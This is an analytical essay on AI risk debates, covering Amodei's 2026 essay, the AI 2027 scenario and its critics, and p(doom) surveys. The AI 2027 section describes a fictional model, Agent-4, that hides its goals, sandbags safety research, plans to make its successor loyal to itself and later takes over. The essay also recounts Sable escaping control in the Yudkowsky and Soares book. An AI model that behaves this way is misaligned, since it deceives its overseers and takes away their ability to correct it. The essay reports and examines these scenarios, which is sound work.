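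The change of administration explains more of the American turn than the essays do. The Republican platform promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, months before Altman and Amodei published their essays. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, three weeks before Vance spoke. Shivaram (2025), reporting for NPR, linked the speech to Trump's criticism of Biden's more careful approach.

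Andreessen's manifesto may have had more influence, since it came out nine months before the platform. He also endorsed Trump in July 2024 and gave AI policy as one of his reasons. Because he was also an investor in AI companies, it is hard to separate the effect of his ideas from that of his money and connections.

Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift", and the free-market R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised its rejection of precaution. The policy suited both groups, but their approval does not show that they caused it. Most likely, the election decided the policy, and the stories of abundance and of a race gave the new government a way to defend it.

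### *The Adolescence of Technology*

By January 2026, Amodei thought the reaction against the warnings had gone too far. In a 20,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that some of "the least sensible voices" had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through social media. They had talked about risk in a "quasi-religious" way and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence. He thought a backlash had been inevitable, but opportunity now drove many political decisions even though the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. He objected to prophecies of both doom and salvation because neither helps people deal with the real world.

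Amodei reused his country of geniuses, defining it almost word for word as he had in *Machines of Loving Grace*. This time he asked readers to imagine that they were a national security adviser and that 50 million such geniuses had appeared somewhere in about 2027. The adviser would have to ask whether the country had hostile goals and whether terrorists or a dictator could use it. Even a peaceful one might cause mass unemployment or change the world too quickly for people to cope. In 2024 he had described the same geniuses curing cancer. The difference came from framing, which means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out, such as its dangers or its benefits.

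He took the risk of losing control seriously but rejected the argument that training will inevitably make AI seek power. That argument, he wrote, assumes that a model pursues a single goal, whereas real models pick up many human-like personalities from their training text. He found it plausible that some models would become dangerous in stranger ways. One of his examples was that models are trained on many stories about AI rebelling against humanity, which could lead them to expect the same of themselves.

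Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought that Amodei's remedies deserved more attention than his warnings. Amodei wanted governments to begin with transparency rules and add stricter ones if evidence of danger grew. He also supported progressive taxes to share the wealth. He called stopping AI or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would continue. He wanted democracies to deny those countries chips and use the resulting lead of a few years to build AI more carefully. He wrote about the pace of AI development again in a September 2026 essay.

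The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz liked much of the essay. But in a reply titled *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he accused Amodei of "asymmetric bothsidesism", a show of balance that was harder on people who spoke plainly about the danger. He also thought the essay narrowed the range of options.

The documents of 2023 partly support Amodei's account. Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes on data centers fits his description of extreme demands. But Yudkowsky had called extinction the most likely result under present conditions, which is weaker than calling it inevitable, and his argument did not require an AI with a single goal. The pause letter asked for a halt of six months. The extinction statement was one sober sentence, and Amodei had signed it himself. Amodei also did not show that the tone of the warnings caused the backlash. Newsom did not complain about tone in his veto message, and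 a new president and heavy investment could have changed American policy anyway.

Amodei also used vivid language. He wrote that he wanted "to jolt people awake", and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also reported that he wrote the essay to jar others. Near the end, he imagined humanity succumbing to "slavery and destruction". *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*, a UIC Law Library commentary, says he presents himself as the adult in the room, between prophets of doom and reckless accelerationists.

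Quartz said the warning came "from a podium built out of venture capital". The essay suits Anthropic in some respects. If nobody can stop the technology, a company that considers itself careful has a good reason to keep building it. Restrictions on chips would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But Amodei also made points that suit the company less, suggesting that governments might tax AI companies in particular and listing those companies among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power.

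Amodei's stake in the conclusion is a reason to examine his argument closely, especially the claim that authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped. He based that claim on AI's enormous economic and military value and the lack of any way to enforce an agreement. Both are good reasons to expect a deal to be difficult, but he did not examine what China's government would accept in return for American limits.

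## AI 2027 and other detailed scenarios

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published *AI 2027* in April 2025, nine months before Amodei asked readers to imagine a country of geniuses appearing in 2027. The story describes month by month how that could happen, and it became the best-known detailed scenario of a fast takeoff. In one of its two endings, almost everyone dies in 2030.

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he wrote a shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which he predicted AI that reasons in written steps, sweeping limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. That record was one reason people took the new scenario seriously.

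### Drafts and war games

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, wrote the first version of AI 2027 in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. Thomas Larsen joined about halfway through, and Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security.

For 2025 and 2026, "AI 2027" mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, it predicts that AI will speed up AI research, which would make the old trends a poor guide. The later forecasts therefore rely more on judgment, and on about 25 war games in which people acted out the arrival of advanced AI.

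AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes the game, which lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It begins in a fictional April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen it. In some games, governments let the company take charge. Some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war. The games help show how people might react under pressure, but they can't test whether anyone will build a superhuman programmer by 2027, because every game starts with one already built.

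More than 100 people commented on drafts of AI 2027, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and technical research. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging, and the team credits him with "the fun parts of the story".

The team wrote the disastrous ending first because they found it the most plausible, and later added a more hopeful one that branches off in October 2027. In the AXRP podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wanted to work out what success would require. They also worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

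### From coding agents to a takeover

The story begins in mid-2025 with AI agents that are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, focuses on AI that can speed up AI research, to stay ahead of its rivals and China. By early 2026, its algorithms are improving 50 percent faster than they would without AI. China's government responds by merging the country's AI research around one company, DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2.

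AI 2027 imagines a company called OpenBrain that builds Agent-3 in March 2027. Agent-3 can do any coding task better and more cheaply than the company's best engineer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which together do as much work as 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times human speed. Research speeds up only fourfold, because experiments still need scarce computing power. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain makes a year of progress in algorithms every week.

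Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. In the team's explanation, OpenBrain trains its models by rewarding them for succeeding at difficult tasks and for appearing honest, but outside a few areas it cannot tell honest answers from answers that merely look honest. Agent-4 ends up valuing success and influence, and treats the company's rules as obstacles. It hides this and holds back on safety research that could expose it. It also plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

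Researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4 and the copies do better on some safety tasks. Noise should make a system worse, unless the system was using some of its ability to do the task badly. But the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. After someone leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

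In the first ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain continues without slowing down, and superintelligence arrives by December 2027. The American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, make a deal that looks like peace to the humans. Robots build factories that build more robots, and in 2030 the AI no longer needs people and kills them with a biological weapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

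Lifland is much less sure about the killing, the most memorable event in *AI 2027*, than about the loss of control. He put the chance that a misaligned superintelligence would kill all humans at less than 50 percent, because sparing them would take very few of its resources. He said many on the team had put it close to 50 percent when they wrote the story.

### The case for detail

The team said it wrote so specifically mainly because concrete predictions let others check later who was right, and because having to say what happens next exposes problems that can go unnoticed in a general argument.

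In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them. But it defines deployment as release outside the company and uses its most dangerous models only internally, so the British government knows nothing about them. An official who read only the promise might think it covered every powerful model, but following one model through the story month by month shows that it does not.

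The AI Futures Project later proposed that people who recommend AI policies should test them in the same way, by writing a scenario in which a government adopts the policy. For example, someone who proposes an international pause would have to specify who calls it, how each country checks the other's data centers, and why a country that is behind would not cheat. In a discussion on the project's blog, Kokotajlo said he counts it against a plan if it works only when a major government or company acts against its own interests. He does not consider this decisive, because leaders sometimes do behave irrationally.

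The AI 2027 team tried to write a version of the hopeful ending in which making AI safe takes much longer than two or three months. Lifland said they had trouble writing anything that seemed realistic, because it required countries to cooperate in ways they found hard to believe. Their difficulty is some evidence that such an ending is unrealistic, but they may have missed a realistic version. In 2026 they published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which includes the cooperation they would recommend.

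The third advantage Lifland named is that a scenario feels more pressing and real than an abstract argument. This is true, but it doesn't make the scenario more accurate, since a story about a country that handles AI well would have the same advantage.

### A curve that reaches infinity

*AI 2027* came with five research supplements, including a computer model for forecasting when AI could do all of a company's coding. The most thorough criticism of that model was *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) by titotal, the pseudonym of a computational physicist.

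Part of the model extended METR's time horizon into the future, measured at an 80 percent success rate instead of 50. The forecasters gave roughly equal weight to two kinds of growth. In one, the horizon doubled at a steady rate. In the other, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, starting at 4.5 months. The total time for an endless series of such doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

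The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, however short it starts. A reader named Peter Johnson tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The full model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

In a post answering critics, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had built this curve in a "quick-and-dirty" way, but replied that nobody should apply it to such absurd starting points and that its forecasters had relied more on a second model. Lifland also has a reason to expect growth of roughly this shape. If AI eventually beats the best humans at tasks of every length, its horizon will have no upper limit, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. This is a fair argument that the doublings will speed up at some point, but it doesn't establish when, or why each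 should take 10 percent less time than the last rather than 2 or 20 percent.

The forecasters also disagreed about how long a horizon full coding automation would require. Lifland chose 10 years and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, an 80-fold difference. If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, this difference alone moves the forecast date by more than two years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but they maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. In July 2025 they updated the model, which moved its median forecast 1.5 years later, a large change for something forecast to be about two years away. They also replaced a graph they had publicized after finding that it didn't show a typical result of their model. Titotal was right that the model was fragile, which leaves the date poorly supported but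 doesn't establish that AI will take much longer.

Another critic, Steve Newman, questioned the scenario's account of what happens after AI can code. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering under which, if a fraction f of a job cannot be sped up, the whole job can go at most 1/f times as fast. If 5 percent of research cannot be automated, for example, research can go at most 20 times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on a much larger speedup.

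The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that once AI is better than the best people at every research task, no task remains that only humans can do. He agreed that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold research back. The disagreement is therefore about how much a brilliant researcher can learn from a limited number of experiments, which nobody has measured for researchers better than any human.

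### One path and many

Suppose that a scenario has ten steps, and that each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the exact path is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11 percent

Even if every step in *AI 2027* seems likely, the whole story is unlikely because all of its steps would have to happen. It has far more than ten, and some are much less likely than 80 percent. Lifland put the chance of AI developing Agent-4's particular goals at perhaps 10 or 20 percent, and the exact story cannot be more likely than that.

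It doesn't follow that a takeover has a probability of 11 percent or less. As Yudkowsky pointed out about extinction, other paths can reach the same outcome, and their probabilities have to be added:

P(takeover) = P(takeover by this path) + P(takeover by any other path)

If the ten-step path ends in a takeover, the total probability of a takeover is at least 11 percent. How much higher it is depends on what happens when a step fails. For instance, if Chinese spies fail to steal Agent-2, Chinese engineers might build something similar. If there is an even chance that another event will substitute for each failed step, every stage has a 90 percent chance of success, and the probability of reaching the end rises to 35 percent. If a substitute occurs nine times out of ten, it rises to 82 percent.

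These figures are made up, and nobody knows how often a substitute would appear. But the calculation shows that the most important objections are to steps shared by nearly every version of the story, such as AI becoming able to do AI research, or training producing hidden goals. The theft of Agent-2 matters less, because the story could do without it. A takeover of this kind can't be more likely than the least likely step that every version needs, so showing that one of those steps is improbable would show that any such takeover is improbable.

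Writing down the most likely event at every point creates a different distortion. Lifland's example was a very unusual event with a 3 percent chance of happening in any month. A writer who always chooses the likelier option would never include it, yet the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is about 63 percent. Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably had too few surprises for this reason.

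Surprises can also delay AI. The AI Futures Project gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30 percent chance. None is likely enough to include in the scenario, but if they are independent, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one will happen, so a scenario that leaves them all out will usually show AI advancing too quickly.

### The date in the title

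This is partly why the team chose a year that most of them thought was too early. When the scenario came out, they considered 2027 the most likely single year (their mode), but their medians were later. A year with a 20 percent chance is the most likely one if every other year has less, even though there is an 80 percent chance that the event will happen in another year or never. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was 2027 when the team started writing and 2028 by the time they published. They considered moving the story back a year but decided that this would take too much work.

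The team explained the difference in a footnote from the start, but many readers took the 2027 in the title as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the team added a note to the front page to prevent this misunderstanding. By then the scenario had been online for more than seven months, and almost a million people had visited the site in the first few weeks. Lifland said the exact year got more attention than they had expected.

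Many critics thought even the later medians were too early. *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper by computer scientists that also came out in April 2025, predicted that AI would change the economy over decades. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had worked on the scenario's timelines, also expected slower progress because of bottlenecks in research, commercial pressures and government intervention. They found the scenario far-fetched at the time, but a year later they wrote that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close to our reality".

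The team's forecast dates moved in both directions. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI at the level of top experts was about 2030. He and his colleagues had also begun to forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than the team had expected.

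Four months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that doesn't depend on time horizons. It starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was 5 months, and that an automated coder would require an uplift of 20. The time remaining is then

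5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That points to the middle of 2028. The weakest input is the estimate of present uplift. A METR study put it between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees estimated their own at about 4. An uplift of 1.2 moves the date to the middle of 2029, and an uplift of 4 moves it to the autumn of 2027. That range of about two years is still wide, but this method cannot produce an infinite result from any starting point.

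### How the predictions did

In February 2026 the team compared its predictions for 2025 with events. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65 percent as fast as in the story, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. By August 2026 the team's estimate was 70 to 90 percent. Some of the clearest comparisons are these:

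| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| AI companies are worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October 2025 |
| AI scores 85 percent on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5 percent |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months |
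| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | This had not happened by August 2026 |

The team considered its forecast of public concern its largest error. The poll it had chosen to measure concern showed no increase by August 2026, although the team thought people were paying much more attention to AI than a year earlier.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their own predictions, so outside assessments matter. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, run by someone with no connection to the team, lists the evidence for and against each prediction, but it relies partly on the team's grading and so is not fully independent. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, judged in December that the technical forecasts were roughly on track and the political ones were not. For example, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were still competing with each other. Nardo found the same pattern in *What 2026 Looks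 Like*, in which Kokotajlo was right about chatbots and agents but wrongly expected a surge of AI propaganda. She explained that forecasters can extrapolate from past growth in computing power but have no similar trend to use for predicting what a government will do.

The latest measurements also suggest that AI progress is behind the scenario's timeline. According to a version of the team's 2025 model that matches the scenario's dates, by the end of 2026 AI should succeed 80 percent of the time on coding tasks that take people about 120 hours, or three working weeks. METR measured 27 hours in November 2026, but for a 50 percent success rate and on harder tasks, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. If they were, the gap would be at least two doublings, or seven to eight months at the current pace.

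Being several months late is a modest error for a forecast that many people had dismissed as science fiction. Most other forecasters made the opposite mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that the public, AI researchers and forecasters with excellent records had all expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Of the groups he compared, it was mainly the heads of AI companies who had been too optimistic, and only slightly.

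This record supports the first part of the causal chain, in which coding agents improve and begin to speed up research, but it is very little evidence about the rest. The team wrote that its forecasts up to the end of 2026 were much better grounded than the later ones. Nobody can yet grade the forecasts of Agent-4's hidden goals, the committee's vote or the takeover, which depend heavily on politics and on the behavior of systems that do not exist. Readers who see that the early chapters were nearly right may come to trust the later ones as well, although the team had far less evidence for them.

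Titotal had warned about a similar effect, suggesting that *AI 2027* spread so widely because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous. Titotal thought few readers would check 300 lines of code, but many would feel reassured that the code existed. Titotal objected above all to people basing life decisions on such a model. Lifland thought the criticism was too dismissive of this kind of work, and that a flawed model was more useful to the public than private guesses. Both can be right, since publishing the code let titotal find the errors but also made the story more convincing to people who never looked at the code.

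### A grid and a parable

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, dealt with the problem of detail differently. Instead of one main story, it published five scenarios with ten endings between them, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a rapid takeoff. CFG drew partly on morphological analysis, in which researchers list the main uncertainties, write down several possible values for each, and combine them. Three uncertainties with three values each, for example, give 27 combinations. The researchers discard the combinations that contradict themselves and develop a few that differ widely.

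CFG also borrowed from the Delphi method, in which experts give their views, see the rest of the group's, and can then revise their own. CFG described its approach as pragmatic and did not present it as an academic method that others could simply repeat.

A grid like this is better suited to testing a policy. If a law helps in four scenarios and does harm in the fifth, an official learns which uncertainty matters most to that law. Readers are also less likely to mistake one story for a forecast. But they may assume that each of the five scenarios has a one in five chance, though nothing in the method makes them equally likely. Ten endings are also harder to remember than two, which may be one reason *AI 2027* attracted more attention.

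In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky had argued this less firmly in his article for TIME. The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes its makers' control, gathers resources and eventually destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers that real events would not follow this course, since they claim to know only the outcome and not the path to it.

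They compare this to chess, where a beginner playing a world champion can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. The comparison correctly separates the outcome from the path, as the arithmetic above does. It also means that no mistake in the story of Sable counts against the book, whereas Kokotajlo's team can be wrong about a year or a company and have to say so. The beginner can be sure because the champion is known to be much stronger and trying to win. People dispute both points about AI, and the story assumes them, so the argument for them has to come from the rest of the book.

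### Readers in government

Kokotajlo said his team's first priority for AI 2027 was to be correct, its second was to explain the ideas clearly to a wide audience, and reaching powerful groups was "maybe third". Officials still read it, and congressional staff members have taken part in the team's war games, along with journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The most senior known reader of AI 2027 is Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025 he appeared on the podcast of *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo, and said he had read the paper by that earlier guest. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

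This was a more open answer than his speech in Paris three months earlier. He treated a loss of control as a serious question, not as science fiction. But his reason for not pausing was the race with China, which he had also stressed in Paris. That race is central to *AI 2027*, in which Chinese spies steal a model and China is two months behind. *AI 2027* was meant to show how a race leads people to ignore warnings, but a reader who already feared losing to China could find just as much support in it for going faster.

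In July 2025, the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. It recommended research into how AI systems work and how to control them, but it also called for removing rules that slowed AI development. Vance had already emphasized speed in his Paris speech, before *AI 2027* came out, and the safety research had many other supporters. Showing that the scenario changed a decision would require evidence such as a memo that cites it, an official's account of changing their mind because of it, or a policy that changed after officials read it. Vance's interview shows only that he had read it and could discuss the problem it raised.

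## Why experts disagree after hearing the same arguments

The critic titotal and the team behind *AI 2027* read each other's work closely, and both sides kept most of their views. Experts disagree even more about how likely catastrophe is than about when advanced AI will arrive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from 0 percent, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to almost 100 percent, by Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The estimates vary partly because people are judging the likelihood of different events. But a large gap remains even when people answer the same question after months of debate.

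### What a p(doom) figure states

A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a similar catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). Two people's figures can be compared only if they refer to the same outcome, over the same period and under the same conditions.

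Several estimates of about 10 percent published in the autumn of 2026 referred to different risks. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, put the risk of an AI takeover at about 10 percent in the next year alone (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). A takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, but a 10 percent risk in one year is much higher than the same risk spread over a century.

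In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) cites two higher figures. The table compares them with Christiano's figure and the median from a large survey.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | Next year | None stated | About 10% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
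| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None stated | None stated | About 50% |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None stated | None stated | 5% |

Williams's 70 percent figure is for a future with no regulation or slowdown. Suppose he thought there was an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would cut the risk to 10 percent. His overall estimate would then be 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 40 percent, so a headline that left out the condition would overstate it by 30 percentage points.

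One person can also hold several p(doom)s at once. In 2023 Christiano gave a 22 percent chance to an AI takeover, a 20 percent chance to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46 percent chance to humanity having somehow irreversibly damaged its future within the same period. He added that he might say 33 percent one day and 66 percent the next. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts him at about 50 percent, close to his figure for the broadest outcome.

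Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI, often called p(doom), are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no established theory for predicting it, so a p(doom) is a personal judgment expressed as a number. This is a good reason to distrust the difference between 8 and 12 percent, but a weaker reason to ignore the subject, because a government that does nothing is also acting on a guess about the risk.

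### How wording moves the number

The best-known survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 15 percent (2,778 people) took part. Each participant got one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

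| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from loss of control cannot be more probable than one from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. Similarly, the forecasters in Istanbul thought a diplomatic break more likely when the question supplied a cause. The doubling in the medians exaggerates the effect, because people favor round numbers and a median can easily jump from 5 to 10. But the means also differ by more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size, and a smaller 2022 survey had the same pattern. Some researchers may also have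 misread the second question and assumed that people had already lost control.

Wording had a bigger effect on the dates researchers predicted. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

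The most extreme example comes from a study of college graduates. Those who answered in percentages gave a median estimate of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Katja Grace, the survey's lead researcher, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that only one study has found this effect and that nobody knows which format gives the better answer. She adds that researchers who had thought hard about advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher figures than the rest. If considering a few other small risks were enough to bring estimates down, these researchers should have given lower ones.

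Critics have suspected that worried people were more likely to take the survey. To check this, Grace looked only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 percent, so committed campaigners did not produce the result. But this also means that many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the question, and 5 percent may be what a careful person says when they have no particular reason to choose another number.

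Selection can still make a large difference elsewhere. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent to a similar question before the event began.

A median also hides how much people disagree. In the 2023 survey, the middle 90 percent of answers to the first question ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the same question, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ranged only from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. The explanations in 18 percent of the models' answers referred to experts, surveys or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating an average of what people had written. Someone who asks a chatbot for its p(doom) will therefore get a number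 that makes experts seem to agree.

Newer surveys do not yet give a comparable figure. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results by June 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35 percent preferred slower progress and 38 percent preferred faster progress. Researchers may have become more worried, but the questions differ, and someone with a p(doom) of 2 percent could reasonably want to slow AI development.

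The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has also set up a standing panel of experts. *Introducing LEAP* gives the average expert's chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23 percent, and of slow progress as 28 percent. A reader objected that the panelists had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030, which is a different quantity. If every panelist gave moderate progress a 60 percent chance, nearly all of them might choose it in 2030.

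### Months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a long, well-organized debate that could test whether experts disagree because they have not heard each other out. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part between June and October 2022. About half were experts on particular dangers, and the others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. They worked in teams and could win money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others.

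Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters still disagreed, despite the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to the same answers. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so later events might have changed some minds.

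In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time for each. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants. Half were worried experts, and half were skeptics, most of them superforecasters. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Neither group moved much toward the other. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent.

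Misunderstanding does not explain this, because members of each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The researchers traced much of the gap to these disagreements:

- how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- how hard it would be, even for a very advanced AI, to kill everyone
- how well society will respond to the danger

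None of these needs to be extreme to produce an enormous gap, because a catastrophe of this kind requires all four to go badly. Suppose that a worried expert gives these steps probabilities of 80, 70, 60 and 60 percent, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, while a skeptic gives 40, 10, 15 and 20 percent. Then

worried: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 20 percent

skeptical: 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.12 percent

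The individual numbers are invented, but they reproduce the two medians. The two people differ by a factor of two to seven on each step and by a factor of 168 on the result, so their results would still differ widely if the skeptic were persuaded on any single step.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was independent testers finding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Each person said what they would believe if this happened and if it did not. On average, they expected that learning the outcome would close only about 5 percent of the gap between them, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. Most of their disagreement was about later events that no early test could settle.

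The two groups were much closer when asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or in well-being. The worried group gave a median probability of 40 percent and the skeptics 30 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls this one of the project's most thought-provoking results. It suggests that many skeptics accepted that AI could do terrible damage and disagreed mainly about how soon, and whether it would amount to extinction. The medians can't be taken to represent experts in general, since the researchers chose only 22 people and picked them because they disagreed. A version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

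### An agent or a tool

The groups also began from different assumptions. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that most predictions of sudden collapse fail. The worried experts started from what happened to other animals when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on several continents. They also gave more weight to arguments with many logical steps, which the skeptics distrusted as a way to make predictions.

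Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar division among 111 AI experts. Experts with one cluster of beliefs see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Experts with the other cluster see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Even so, 77 percent of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

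Supporters of the agent view argue that companies are deliberately building systems that pursue goals over long periods, because such systems are useful. Such a system could have the same reasons to resist control as Bostrom's paperclip maker, and like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, it might learn to look honest without sharing its developers' aims. If it became much more capable than its developers, they might not get a second chance to correct it.

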